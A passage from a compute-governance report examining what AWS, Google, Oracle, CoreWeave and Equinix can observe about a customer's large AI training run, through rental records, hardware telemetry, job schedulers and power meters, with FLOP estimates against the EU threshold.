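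EC2 instance attestation, an AWS feature from 2025, might help because it allows someone to check that a virtual machine is running trusted software (Wilson, 2026, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*). In principle, a provider could ask large customers to start from an approved image with a known driver and agent, and use attestation to confirm that they had. However, AWS presents the feature as a way for customers to protect sensitive data, and many developers would object to giving up control of their operating system, since that control is part of why they chose virtual machines.

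### Reading the guest's memory

On most systems, the hypervisor can read a virtual machine's memory because it allocates that memory. The memory contains the training program and the text on its way to the GPUs, so a provider may be able to tell what the machine is doing without relying on the customer's driver. AWS and Google have made different choices about whether to allow the hypervisor this access.

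AWS has designed its servers to prevent its own staff from reaching customer data. Nearly all current EC2 machines use the Nitro System, which has three parts. Separate AWS-designed cards handle storage and network traffic. A security chip checks that nobody has altered the server's firmware. The third part is a deliberately small hypervisor with no command line and no way for an engineer to log in. AWS says that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system, but that its staff can use only a restricted set of commands on Nitro, none of which can reach customer data.

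AWS says that no "system or person" has a mechanism to log in to EC2 servers or read the memory of virtual machines, which would rule out automated scans as well as access by employees. In a statement quoted by AWSInsider (2024), AWS also said that its employees have no mechanism to reach data that customers send to a GPU, and it named the P5 machines in the example among those covered.

For the main outside review, AWS commissioned the security firm NCC Group to examine seven claims about Nitro. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, concluded that the design supported all seven. These include claims that AWS employees can't log in to a host, that administrative commands can't reach customer content, that AWS logs every use of those commands, and that hosts run only tested and signed software.

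Redford and Kuan say they relied on interviews with AWS engineers and on AWS's documents, did no hands-on testing, and couldn't confirm that AWS had built the system as designed. The hypervisor, the firmware and the Nitro cards were outside the review's scope. The review is therefore good evidence that AWS has a coherent design for keeping its staff out of customers' machines, but not that the servers behave as designed.

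Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a new component of the hypervisor that controls all access to a virtual machine's memory. AWS has proved mathematically that this component keeps each machine's data private, assuming among other things that the hardware works correctly. The proof covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and AWS plans to let outsiders inspect the code and the proof. So far AWS has announced the component only for machines with its own Graviton5 processors. The p5 machines in the example use AMD processors, so they don't have it yet.

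These protections apply to a machine's contents, and AWS can still take all the readings in the table above. AWS says the Nitro design allows performance monitoring.

Google does read guest memory, for the narrow purpose of finding signs of an intruder. Its VM Threat Detection service scans from the hypervisor, without an agent in the virtual machine. Google Cloud's *Use Virtual Machine Threat Detection* lists cryptocurrency-mining software, other malware and rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence) as its targets. The service scans each virtual machine's memory as soon as the customer creates the machine and every 30 minutes after that, according to Google Cloud.

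Google launched VM Threat Detection as an option for customers of its paid security product, who can turn it on or off. It also doesn't cover every machine. Google Cloud says in *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* that the service never processes memory from Confidential machines, on which the processor keeps memory encrypted. A developer who wanted to keep Google's scanner out could therefore leave the service off, or choose a Confidential machine if Google offered one with the right GPUs.

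A scanner that recognises mining software could probably be adapted to recognise common training software too, since both leave familiar programs in memory. It would still have trouble measuring the training run, because the weights sit mostly in the GPU's own memory, which a scan of the virtual machine's ordinary memory wouldn't reach. Google might therefore detect that a customer was training a model without knowing how large the model was.

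AWS would have to do much more to offer the same kind of scan. It would need to install new signed software on its hosts and reverse a restriction that, according to Wilson, is part of its service terms. The hardware does not prevent this, and Redford and Kuan say their review gives no assurance about later changes to the system or to AWS's policy, whether voluntary or forced.

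## Bare-metal servers: Oracle and CoreWeave

A provider that leases bare metal puts no hypervisor on its servers, so it has nowhere to run a memory scan like Google's, and it may have no software on the machine at all. Companies sell two products as bare metal. One is an empty server on which the customer installs everything, and the provider may see much less of it than AWS sees of an EC2 machine. The other is a cluster whose scheduling and monitoring software the provider runs, which lets it learn almost as much as the operator of a managed training service.

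### An Oracle server without Oracle's software

Oracle rents out empty GPU servers through its cloud business. For the example run, the developer would lease 512 of them. Suppose it installs its own operating system and leaves out all of Oracle's software. Oracle would still know which servers it had leased to the developer and for how long, which gives the same FLOP ceiling as on EC2. For anything more, it would need equipment that doesn't depend on the customer's operating system:

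| Source | What it measures | How often | Can the customer alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation records | Type, number and location of servers, with start and end times | At each change | No |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Power, temperatures, fans, hardware faults | Whenever the provider asks, and when a fault occurs | Not if the provider has closed the link between server and BMC |
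| Switches between the GPU servers | Bytes, packets and errors at each port | The provider decides | Not the counts, though it can change the traffic |
| Provider-controlled network cards | Traffic to storage, other services and the internet | The provider decides; customers' dashboards often show one- or five-minute figures | Not the counts, though it can change the traffic |
| Network storage | Reads, writes and bytes for each volume | As for network cards | Not the counts, though it can store its data elsewhere |

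The BMC runs whenever the server has power, even if the operating system has crashed. Providers reach it over a separate management network, usually through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers remotely. For one of its GPU servers, Cisco lists hardware inventory, health, logs and alerts as functions of the BMC, and monitoring and control of how the server boots as functions of Redfish. On many GPU servers, the BMC can also read each GPU's power and temperature. What else it can read from the chips depends on the server and its firmware.

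A customer with full control of a server may be able to reach the BMC from the operating system and try to change its settings or firmware. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a review of GPU clouds for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that some smaller providers give customers direct access to the BMC. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out GPUs, instead disables both channels that connect the operating system to the BMC.

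Oracle collects some hardware data from bare-metal servers without the customer's help. Oracle's *Infrastructure Health Metrics* describes a count of faults in the processors, memory, internal connections, network interface and management controller, which customers get without enabling monitoring on the server. Oracle also emails customers about faults within one business day, according to its *Compute Health Monitoring for Bare Metal Instances*. Much of this data probably comes from the BMC. The data helps customers replace a failing server, but Oracle can learn very little about a program from a fault in the memory it was using.

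The provider can learn more from the network. GPU servers in a training cluster exchange results through RDMA, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the operating system. The traffic still passes through the provider's switches, which count it at every port. Since the provider has to keep its customers' traffic separate, it also knows which ports belong to which customer.

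How often the provider reads those counts affects what it can learn. If the example run processed 16 million tokens at each step, its 12 trillion tokens would take 750,000 steps of about 8.3 seconds each. Readings taken every second should show traffic rising and falling with each step. One-minute totals would each combine about seven steps and show only heavy, constant traffic, so the provider could suspect a large training run but couldn't count its steps.

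Traffic to storage and the internet usually takes a different route. Nanos and colleagues explain that bare-metal providers such as Oracle and CoreWeave have to move networking, storage and security work onto data processing units (DPUs), network cards with their own processors, much as AWS does with its Nitro cards. Although the customer controls the operating system, the provider controls the DPU that connects the server to storage and the internet. The provider can measure how much data passes through the DPU, but it can't read data the customer has encrypted.

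As on SageMaker, the size of stored files is a clue to the size of the model, though checkpoints are harder to interpret than finished weights. In a common setup, each checkpoint takes up about 14 bytes per parameter, because it contains running averages for every weight as well as the weights, so a checkpoint of the example's 140-billion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes. If Oracle's storage service received two terabytes at regular intervals, Oracle could guess the number of parameters, but the same amount of data could also be the weights alone, at two bytes each, of a model seven times as large.

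To estimate the total computation by the rule of thumb, Oracle would need to know the number of parameters, steps and tokens per step. It might infer the number of parameters and steps from storage and network traffic, but it would have to guess the number of tokens per step. It also wouldn't see checkpoints that the developer kept on the servers' own drives.

### The agent that Oracle installs by default

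Many customers will have Oracle's software on their servers because they never removed it. Oracle's current standard images come with the Oracle Cloud Agent, a program that runs in the customer's operating system and manages a set of plugins. Custom images built from these include the agent too. Customers can disable the plugins when they launch a server or later, or uninstall the agent.

One plugin reports processor, memory, disk and network use. It takes a reading every ten seconds and sends six at a time, once a minute, according to Oracle's *Compute Instance Metrics*. Without the agent, these readings stop, but Oracle's storage and networking services still take their own readings outside the server.

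GPU readings take more effort to set up. Oracle's *Enabling GPU metrics with the OCA HPC plugin* explains that, to add them to an existing server, the customer has to enable a separate plugin and create a policy that allows its servers to publish the results. Oracle charges for the two sets of metrics this creates, which include GPU utilisation, memory use, power, temperature and memory errors, as well as RDMA traffic and faults on the cluster network. Oracle would then have several of the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used to recognise training, but every ten seconds instead of every second.

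Customers can tamper with Oracle's agent, as they can with the CloudWatch agent on EC2. They could also cut it off by not giving the server the public internet address or special gateway it needs to reach Oracle's monitoring service. Removing the agent may cause some inconvenience, because another of its plugins keeps servers authenticated to the cluster network. The customer would need a substitute, such as the older Oracle package that the plugin replaces.

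If a server has internet access, the agent also checks for new versions of itself and installs them. Oracle could therefore, in principle, use an update to start collecting a new reading from every customer who had left the agent running and allowed the plugin to publish. The contract with each customer would determine whether Oracle could use that reading for anything beyond maintenance.

### EC2 with the hypervisor removed

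Comparing AWS's bare-metal machines with its virtual machines isolates the effect of the hypervisor better than comparing Oracle with AWS, because the two companies differ in many other ways. Some EC2 machine types have a ".metal" size, which gives the customer the whole server without a hypervisor, though Nitro cards still connect it to AWS's network and storage. AWS's *Amazon EC2 C7gn metal instance is now available* (2024) announced one such size, for a type with fast networking and no GPUs. Customers choose bare metal for software that needs direct access to hardware features, or whose licence or support terms rule out virtual machines, according to AWS's *Instances built on the Amazon Nitro System*.

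In its list of EC2 metrics, AWS excludes bare-metal machines from one group, the readings that EC2 takes of a machine's traffic to network storage. The group has eight metrics:

- the number of reads and writes, and the bytes moved in each direction (four metrics)
- whether the machine tried to exceed its storage limits (two)
- how much burst capacity it has left (two, on some smaller machines only)

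The storage service has separate metrics for each volume, so AWS can still see some of this traffic. The Nitro card handles storage traffic with or without a hypervisor, so AWS probably could count it on bare metal too and has chosen not to publish the result.

AWS makes no such exception for network traffic, status checks, built-in drives or processor use. The lack of an exception for processor use is odd, because AWS describes that reading as roughly the sum of the guest's and the hypervisor's use, and a bare-metal machine has neither. AWS may get the figure from another source on these machines, or its list of exceptions may be incomplete.

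AWS therefore loses fairly little visibility by removing the hypervisor. In principle, the greatest loss would be access to the machine's memory, but AWS says it has already given that up on Nitro virtual machines. Oracle's metrics also change only slightly. Oracle reports whether a machine is up or down only for virtual machines, and counts hardware faults only for bare metal. Most of its other readings from inside a machine come from the same agent on both.

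### CoreWeave and the job queue

CoreWeave also uses bare metal, but most of its customers probably don't receive an empty server. Nanos and colleagues describe three offerings. CoreWeave will lease servers without a scheduler, much like Oracle's. It also sells a managed cluster running Kubernetes, software that places containers on machines and restarts them when they fail. Its third product, SUNK, runs Slurm on top of Kubernetes. Slurm is a job queue that researchers have long used on supercomputers, and CoreWeave steers new customers who want it to SUNK.

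To run anything on such a cluster, the developer must describe it to the scheduler. In Kubernetes the description is a pod specification (a pod is one or more containers that run together). It names the container image and can include the start command, the number of GPUs, the storage to attach and any environment variables. Slurm records a job's name, the user who submitted it, the servers it used, and when it started and ended. In SUNK the two systems exchange this information, and Slurm's controller has information about every workload on the cluster.

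From these records, CoreWeave could tell whether a customer was training one large model or many smaller ones, which EC2's rental records don't show. The example run would appear in the queue as a single job on 512 servers, while twenty smaller models would appear as twenty jobs. An operator could often also tell from the priorities in the queue which job the customer cared about most. Nanos and colleagues report that AI developers give their main pre-training run top priority and fill spare machines with a backlog of small experiments, such as trials of different learning rates or data mixtures. The scheduler can interrupt those experiments when the main run needs more machines.

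As on SageMaker, the customer can choose meaningless names but has to give the right number of servers. A developer could also submit one job that occupied the whole cluster for 72 days and use its own scheduler to run whatever it liked inside that job. CoreWeave's records would then be no more informative than EC2's.

CoreWeave also collects data from the GPUs. According to Nanos and colleagues, it wrote its own monitoring programs with NVIDIA's NVML library because the standard NVIDIA tools left out some temperature sensors that help diagnose failing hardware. Other programs monitor the network between servers, and CoreWeave combines both kinds of data to find the cause of a fault. If several servers attached to the same switch port report errors, it suspects the switch. If the errors follow one server to a new position, it suspects the server or its cables.

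An ordinary monitoring counter could provide the utilisation figure missing from the FLOP calculation. An H100 does most of a model's arithmetic in units called tensor cores, and NVIDIA's monitoring software can report the share of time they are active. Nanos and colleagues include an estimate of operations per second based on this counter in their criteria for GPU clouds, and they write that CoreWeave's clusters met all the criteria. If the tensor cores in the example were active 40 per cent of the time, CoreWeave could multiply that share by the H100's peak speed and the hours used to get about 10²⁵ FLOP.

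That estimate would be much better than an upper limit calculated from chip-hours, but not exact. CoreWeave would need to know the number format, and the counter includes work the developer repeats after a crash. Providers can also collect the wrong counter. When Nanos and colleagues tested a cluster from Fluidstack, another GPU provider, its dashboard was using a counter for a different part of the chip instead of the tensor cores. Fluidstack corrected it the next day.

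These readings are harder to tamper with than on EC2 because, as on SageMaker, the customer's programs normally run in containers. CoreWeave restricts its containers enough that some users complain they can't run standard profiling tools. Containers are not a very strong barrier, though. In 2025 the security firm Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's container software that let a program break out of its container and take control of the server. Nanos and colleagues exploited it at more than a dozen providers that hadn't installed the fix. CoreWeave puts only one customer on a machine at a time and restores the machine to a clean state before giving it to another. Those measures protect the next customer, but they wouldn't ensure that the readings were accurate if a customer had taken over its own server.

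CoreWeave's employees can't necessarily look at all this data. Nanos and colleagues write that privileged access goes through a system with customer approvals and keystroke-level logs of each session. Their account is useful because they tested clusters themselves, for about five days each, and interviewed more than 140 users. But they couldn't audit providers' internal security, and their details about CoreWeave's security probably come from the company. SemiAnalysis also sells research to the industry it rates, and CoreWeave quotes its praise in marketing.

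CoreWeave could also learn about workloads through Weights & Biases, which it bought in 2025. Developers use Weights & Biases software to record training progress, including the model's error at each step. A developer that rented servers from CoreWeave and kept its logs on Weights & Biases would give one corporate group roughly the same information that a SageMaker customer gives AWS. However, Weights & Biases is a separate service with its own terms, and the developer could keep its logs elsewhere.

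A provider's view of bare metal can therefore be much better than its view of a virtual machine. If the example run used an EC2 machine without the CloudWatch agent, AWS would have rental records and measurements taken from outside the machine. On a managed CoreWeave cluster, the provider could also see the job, its history and detailed GPU readings. Nebius, one of CoreWeave's main competitors, offers a similar managed Slurm service on virtual machines, which Nanos and colleagues found performed as well as bare metal, so the presence of a hypervisor doesn't reliably separate the two kinds of product.

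### Administrator access on SageMaker HyperPod

SageMaker HyperPod is AWS's service for persistent training clusters. AWS manages the cluster, but customers can log in to the servers as administrators. HyperPod runs on the same GPU machines as EC2, and customers typically pay more for them, according to *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, a later SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026). For the higher price, AWS checks the machines' health and replaces those that fail.

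Because customers have administrator access, as on EC2, AWS can't fully trust readings from inside the server. But AWS controls the service that creates and replaces servers, so it would still know about every machine in the cluster.

How much AWS knows about jobs depends on which scheduler the developer chooses. With Slurm, the scheduler and its records sit on one of the cluster's own machines, which the developer can administer, so AWS may get only a list of machines. With Kubernetes, AWS runs the scheduler's control plane and receives the pod specifications, which come close to describing the job.

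AWS added another reason to choose Kubernetes in December 2025 with what it calls checkpointless training. GPUs keep spare copies of one another's parts of the model, so if a machine fails, its replacement can recover the weights from other machines and continue the run. The developer has to submit the job through AWS's HyperPod training software, which follows the run fairly closely because it must keep track of the job's processes to restart the right ones.

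### Why operators collect so much

Large clusters break down often. Nanos and colleagues cite Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, which had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 H100s, or one for every 2,111 GPU-days. At the same rate, the example run of 294,912 GPU-days would have about 140 interruptions, or nearly two a day. Some customers of well-rated providers have reported rates more than five times as high.

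Each failure can stop the whole run, because the servers have to exchange results at every step. In their 2026 article, Nanos and colleagues calculate the loss when a spare server is ready as follows:

lost GPU-hours ≈ GPUs in the job × (time to notice the failure + half the time between checkpoints + time to restart)

The middle term is there because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, and the developer has to repeat the work done since the last one. With hourly checkpoints, a 15-minute restart and instant detection, the example run would lose 3,072 GPU-hours per failure, or about 6 per cent of the computing time the developer paid for over 140 failures. If someone took an hour to notice each failure, the run would lose another 8 per cent, costing $1.7 million at $3 per GPU-hour.

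Providers can therefore sell good monitoring. Nanos and colleagues estimate that, at equal GPU prices, large training jobs cost 5 to 15 per cent less overall with a top-rated provider than with a middling one. In their 2025 review, they found that CoreWeave charged roughly 10 to 15 per cent more than its direct competitors for managed clusters, and that its monitoring was a large part of how it justified the difference. At Oracle, customers sometimes discovered a bad server before the company's automated systems did and had to report it. Oracle was working on automatic repair at the time.

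Providers also need the data to settle claims under their service guarantees. A guarantee of 99.9 per cent uptime, which Nanos and colleagues consider reasonable for individual servers, would allow about 885 server-hours of downtime across the example run. If downtime exceeded that, the provider might owe the developer money, so both would want a record of when each server failed and came back. These records matter more with NVIDIA's newer GB200 systems, which link 72 GPUs in one rack, because a single faulty part can take the whole rack out of service.

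These incentives give honest customers good reason to leave the monitoring on. A customer that wanted to hide a run would have to give up fast repairs, or at least make them harder, which would be a bigger drawback for larger runs.

A provider could also learn something about the work from how a cluster responds to a failure. When a server fails in a service that answers users' questions, the others keep running and take over its share. In ordinary training, all 512 servers would stop exchanging data, restart together and load the same checkpoint. Oracle could see that pattern in its switch counters even if the customer had removed the agent, and it would have about 140 chances to do so over 72 days. The pattern would be fainter if the developer used AWS's checkpointless training or TorchFT, an open-source alternative, because only part of the cluster has to stop when a machine fails.

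## Colocation: what Equinix knows about a customer's own machines

In a colocation hall, the customer owns the servers, their BMCs, the switches and the cables between them, so the operator has none of the traffic counts or hardware readings that a bare-metal provider can still collect. The operator's records come from selling space and power, letting people and equipment into the building, and keeping the electricity and cooling running.

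Suppose the developer buys its own 512 servers and installs them in a data centre run by Equinix, one of the largest colocation companies. Equinix has more than 240 data centres in 71 metropolitan areas, according to Equinix's *Shared Responsibility Model*.

### What the developer has to order

Equinix needs to know who will pay, and it would probably check the customer's credit for an order this large. Equinix's *Privacy Statement* (2025) lists names, job titles, contact details and payment information among the data the company collects from customers and their employees.

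The terms of a large AI developer's contract would probably be confidential, but Equinix has a public contract template for American state and local governments and educational institutions. Under the template, a customer can't pass its space on to anyone else without Equinix's written consent. Equinix still wouldn't always know who was using the servers, because a cloud company could rent its machines to an AI developer over the internet without giving the developer any of the space.

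The developer also has to order power. NVIDIA's own eight-GPU H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 512 of them need about 5.2 megawatts, plus more for switches and storage. At four servers to a cabinet, they would fill 128 cabinets drawing about 41 kilowatts each. Equinix's *Power Allocation, Usage and Policy Update* (2026) explains that the company measures both space and power in kVA (kilovolt-amperes). For modern servers, the figure in kVA is slightly higher than the figure in kilowatts. The contract sets a "draw cap", and the customer pays extra for exceeding it.

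Ordinary business servers need far less than 41 kilowatts a cabinet, so the order alone would suggest GPUs. Equinix couldn't tell from it which model they were, or be sure the customer was doing AI work, because a company that ran scientific simulations might place the same order. Equinix chooses where in the building the customer's space will be, and it has to run circuits to the cabinets and provide enough cooling. So it would know roughly how the developer planned to lay out its cluster before the first server arrived.

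### Deliveries, doors and cameras

Equinix refuses unscheduled shipments, according to its *Platform Security*. For each delivery, it asks the customer for the carrier, tracking numbers, expected date, size, weight, number of boxes or pallets, and the number of the customer's cage (a fenced-off area of the floor). These details don't include the server model. The staff who handle the boxes could probably read it on the manufacturer's labels, but they would have no obvious reason to record it.

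Equinix may not have a complete record of the equipment that leaves, either. Customers normally have to list equipment on a ticket before removing it, unless they brought it in the same day. But a customer's administrator can authorise trusted staff to remove hardware without a ticket.

Equinix keeps better records of people. On a first visit, each person must show government photo ID that matches the visitor list, register a biometric scan, get an access card and have a photo taken, according to Equinix. Its *Data Center, Digital Services, and Managed Solutions Shared Responsibility Model* lists five security checkpoints on the way in. A private cage has its own card reader or biometric scanner, and by default Equinix puts a camera inside the cage, facing the door.

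With Equinix's approval, a customer can replace the locks and readers on its cage with its own system, or pay to have the camera moved outside the cage. Equinix would still know who entered the building but might not know who opened the cage. It keeps the right to enter the cage in an emergency.

Equinix can learn little about training from either set of records. Some of the about 140 interruptions expected in the example run would require someone to replace a part. Frequent visits would suggest failing hardware, but hardware also fails when it is serving a model. The visitors might work for a maintenance contractor, and the researchers who run the training might never come to the building.

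### Cables that Equinix installs but doesn't monitor

A cross-connect is a cable that links a customer's equipment to a carrier, another customer or another of the customer's own spaces in the data centre. Equinix installs the cable, so it knows the cable's type and where both ends are, but it doesn't count the traffic. Under the template contract, Equinix "does not monitor any Cross Connects", and the service guarantee covers only the physical cable.

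The heaviest traffic in the example never reaches a cross-connect anyway, because it stays on the developer's own switches and cables inside the cage.

Equinix would learn more if the cluster didn't fit in one cage. The developer might then need hundreds of fibres between two cages, which Equinix would have to install. Such an order would strongly suggest that the machines in both cages worked as a single system. Connections to the outside are a weaker clue, because a service that answers users in text may need as little capacity as the training run.

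### Power readings every 15 minutes

The most detailed information Equinix has about the machines while they run is how much power they use. Customers can see this in Smart View, a portal that also covers temperature, humidity and the state of the building's equipment. According to Equinix's *Power Draw Data*, the portal shows the power drawn by each cage, cabinet and circuit at 15-minute intervals, as a share of the contracted amount. An Equinix employee, API_User, gave the same interval for power in a forum reply about five years ago (*Power API interval queries*), and said the company collected temperature and humidity every 60 minutes. Other operators use similar intervals. Telehouse's *Metered Power Solutions*, for example, gives 15 minutes as the standard interval for measuring demand from its metered customers, which generally have 50 cabinets or more.

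Over 72 days, Equinix would collect 6,912 readings from each circuit. The sample records in Equinix's *Near Real-Time Feeds*, an older guide for programmers, include the customer's name and account number with the power and current. Smart View keeps its data for 12 months, but Equinix's *About Smart View* says customers can ask for older data, so the company evidently keeps some readings longer.

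Equinix has a commercial reason to collect these power readings. According to its *Power Consumption Report Column Definitions*, Equinix adds up the draw of all the circuits in a cage at each interval and takes the highest of the day's 96 totals as the daily peak. It then averages the peaks over 30 days and compares that average with the draw cap. If the developer had a cap of 5,500 kVA and its peaks averaged 5,600 kVA, it would be at about 102 per cent of its cap, and Equinix might charge it for the excess.

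The older guide describes the current and power readings as "instantaneous", so each one is apparently a snapshot, not an average over 15 minutes. With steps of about 8.3 seconds, the example run would complete about 108 steps between snapshots. One reading might be taken while the GPUs are at full power and the next while they are waiting for the network. Equinix would see when the run began, when it ended and any stop of several hours, but a ten-minute crash could fall entirely between two readings. Some circuits and cages also have energy meters, which keep a running total in kilowatt-hours. That total includes the energy used between readings but doesn't show how the power varied, and neither kind of meter counts operations.

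Equinix measures power at its own electrical panels or meters, so the customer can't alter the readings except by changing how much power its machines use. The customer's responsibility begins at the socket where each circuit ends. The power strips inside the cabinets belong to the customer, so if they measure individual servers, Equinix doesn't get those figures. It sees one total for each circuit, which could cover several servers.

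Temperature is a much poorer signal than power. For its service guarantee, Equinix measures the temperature where cool air enters the cabinet and promises to keep it between 18°C and 27°C. If the cooling works, the reading should stay in that range whether the GPUs are training or idle.

Some of the building's electrical equipment probably measures power much more often than every 15 minutes. An electronic circuit breaker has to detect a short circuit within a fraction of a second, and one of the sample alerts in Equinix's guide comes from a "Circuit Breaker with Metering". The trade magazine Mission Critical mentions permanent monitors at circuit panels for power-quality problems such as brief dips and spikes in the supply. Equinix says it delivers 99.9 per cent of its system alerts within 60 seconds of collecting the reading that triggers them. That figure covers delivery time rather than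 how often the sensors take readings, but it suggests that Equinix doesn't hold alarms for the 15-minute cycle.

None of this is evidence that Equinix keeps rapid readings of a customer's power. Protective equipment can take thousands of measurements a second and save only those around a fault. The forum reply says the collection interval for other electrical equipment depends on the manufacturer's limits, but gives no figures.

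### What Equinix says it doesn't look at

Equinix's privacy statement does not cover data that customers control, including data on their own equipment in its buildings. Equinix says of this data, "We do not access or process this information in any manner." Its template contract has a similar clause about anything a customer stores or transmits, and adds that Equinix "does not manage nor monitor Customer's Equipment".

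Equinix does measure how much electricity that equipment uses, so "monitor" must mean something narrower here, presumably watching the machines' software, health or traffic. The promises cover the developer's code, data and weights, so they don't stop Equinix from keeping its own records of power, deliveries and visitors.

Equinix's promises are also easier to believe than a cloud provider's, because Equinix has no hypervisor or agent on the servers and no account to log in with. Its staff could enter the cage and remove a drive, but they couldn't read it if the developer had encrypted it and kept the key.

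The rules on using Equinix's own records are less clear. The company may give visitors' personal data to the authorities where the law requires or permits it, and the template contract allows either side to disclose confidential information under a law, regulation or court order. It isn't obvious whether the power readings count as the customer's information or Equinix's. The contract protects non-public information that the customer discloses to Equinix, but Equinix takes the readings itself and treats information about the operation of its data centres as its own. A lawyer might argue either way about whether Equinix could use the readings, without a legal order, to work out what a customer was doing.

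The US Cloud Act lets American authorities demand data that a cloud provider controls, even if the provider stores it abroad. Colocation companies are typically outside the Act because they don't manage their customers' data, according to *Key players*, a briefing by Rogers (2025) for the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres. Rogers adds that this can change if the company sells a managed service, and cautions that the briefing isn't legal advice. Even if a company is exempt from the Act, authorities might obtain its power or badge records by other legal means.

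### Services that give Equinix more information

Equinix says in its shared-responsibility guide that a colocation customer is responsible for "the majority of the IT stack", and that Equinix takes on more responsibility as the customer buys more services. CoreSite, a competitor, divides responsibility similarly in *How Colocation Supports Compliance in Hybrid IT*.

Technicians are probably the most common exception. Equinix sells their time as Smart Hands and says they can install servers, replace interface cards, take photos, record serial numbers and switch machines off and on. Customers can also order a physical audit of the equipment in their space. The template contract limits Smart Hands to "visual and physical support of hardware" and excludes application support and any access to the customer's data.

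Equinix requires a separate custom order to install equipment totalling more than 100 rack units, according to its *Smart Hands vs. Custom Orders*. (A rack unit is 4.45 centimetres of height in a cabinet.) An eight-GPU H100 server typically takes up eight units, so the developer's 512 servers would take up 4,096 and need a custom order. If Equinix's technicians installed them all, Equinix would know exactly what they were.

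That knowledge would fill the largest gap in Equinix's records, because Equinix normally has to guess the number and model of GPUs from the power order. With an inventory of 4,096 H100s, it could calculate the same ceiling as AWS could, about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The power readings would help confirm that the machines ran for all 72 days.

If the developer asked Smart Hands to replace each failed part, Equinix could also learn from the tickets which servers had failed and when. The developer could handle many interruptions without a ticket, because it controls the BMCs and can restart servers remotely.

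Digital Realty, another large colocation operator, sells similar help, including installing servers, restarting them and drawing diagrams of the equipment in each rack. Its technicians can also send the customer a server's screen output before and after a restart. They might see the machine's model, its operating system or an error message, but probably not the training itself, which developers normally control remotely. How much Digital Realty could see of the example run would therefore depend, as with Equinix, on how much of the work the developer did itself.

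Equinix can see more when a customer also uses its network services. Through Equinix Fabric, a customer can connect to cloud companies over Equinix's own network instead of ordering a cable to each one. Equinix says it has "no mechanisms deployed to monitor or intervene with traffic" on Fabric. But *Observability* describes a stream of metrics and events that Equinix offers customers for their Fabric ports and connections. Both statements can be true if Equinix measures a connection's performance without inspecting its contents. If the developer kept its 24 to 48 terabytes of training data with a cloud company and fetched it through Fabric, Equinix would know which cloud company the developer was connected to and could probably tell roughly how much data had passed.

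Liquid cooling could give the operator a second measure of power. Air cooling usually serves a whole room, so the heat from several customers mixes. A liquid system runs pipes to particular racks, and the operator and customer have to agree beforehand on how much heat each rack will produce. The heat that the liquid carries away is:

heat in kilowatts ≈ 4.2 × litres of water per second × rise in temperature in °C

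Water flowing at one litre a second and warming by 10°C carries away about 42 kilowatts of heat, close to the maximum output of four servers in the example. An operator that measured the flow and both temperatures could estimate each rack's power without an electrical meter, although the estimate would miss any heat removed by fans. Whoever owns the pumps and sensors would have the readings. H100 servers often use air cooling, but NVIDIA's GB200 racks need liquid, so operators will be able to estimate power this way more often with newer hardware. Equinix lists cooling status and leak detection among Smart View's functions, which would let it check that the cooling system was working but not measure how hard a rack was working.

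A customer that buys managed services may no longer have an ordinary colocation arrangement. With Managed Private Cloud, Equinix secures everything up to and including the virtualisation layer, and the customer secures whatever runs above it, much as on EC2. For some managed products, Equinix also becomes a "data processor", a company that handles personal data on someone else's behalf. *IBX Policies* lists terms for a "Managed AI Factory". Knowing that a model was trained "at Equinix" is therefore not enough to know what the company could see.

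### A building with one tenant

Equinix keeps many of its records because it has to separate each customer's power, doors and cables in a shared building. A company that leases a whole building has less need for this separation. It might run its own security desk, divide the floor itself and put its own meters on the cabinets. The tenant could then own even the cage-level records, and the landlord might have only the lease, the building's total electricity use and the data it needs to maintain the equipment it still runs. In a "powered shell", where the tenant also installs its own cooling and backup power, the landlord has even less data.

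Equinix and its partners run a separate line of data centres, called xScale, for very large customers. Under Equinix's privacy statement, Equinix and the partner's companies are jointly responsible for the personal data of xScale customers and contractors, so they still expect to hold some information about visitors. The clause doesn't cover power readings or equipment. Who keeps those would depend on the contract for each building.

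At a little over 5 megawatts, the example run would more likely occupy a large cage or a private hall than a whole building. A run with ten or twenty times as many GPUs might well have a building to itself, so colocation operators may have the least detailed records of the largest runs. But the building's metered electricity use would be easier to interpret, since all of it would come from one tenant's machines and their cooling equipment.

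## What power readings can and cannot show about the work

Equinix knows how much electricity a customer's GPUs use, though it may not know which GPUs are installed. Every operation on a chip uses energy, so a power meter gives the operator a rough check on how much computing was done. If the meter takes readings often enough, their pattern may also help the operator tell training from other work.

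### From kilowatt-hours to FLOP

At their rated maximum of 5.2 megawatts, the example's 512 servers would use about 9.0 gigawatt-hours in 72 days. To convert that energy into operations, Equinix could work out how long it would run a server of a given type, then assume that the server's GPUs worked at peak speed throughout:

FLOP at full utilisation = (energy ÷ power of one server) × GPUs per server × peak operations per second

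The answer depends on the type of server, so the table gives it for three generations of NVIDIA data-centre GPU, from the A100 (the oldest) to the B200 (the newest). The figures use approximate maximum power ratings for eight-GPU servers and 16-bit peak speeds without sparsity.

| GPU | Power of an eight-GPU server | Peak per GPU (trillion operations a second) | GPUs that 5.2 MW can run | FLOP from 9.0 GWh at full utilisation | FLOP at 30 to 50 per cent |
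|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 6.5 kW | 312 | About 6,400 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 0.37 to 0.62 × 10²⁵ |
| H100 | 10.2 kW | 989 | 4,096 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.76 to 1.26 × 10²⁵ |
| B200 | 14.3 kW | 2,250 | About 2,900 | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 to 2.0 × 10²⁵ |

If Equinix didn't know which of the three chips it was powering, its estimate at full utilisation could range from 1.2 to 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a threefold range. Allowing for utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent widens the range to more than fivefold, and the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP falls within it. If Equinix knew the chip, it could, on these assumptions, place a 16-bit run on A100s below the threshold and one on B200s above it, but a run on H100s could be on either side.

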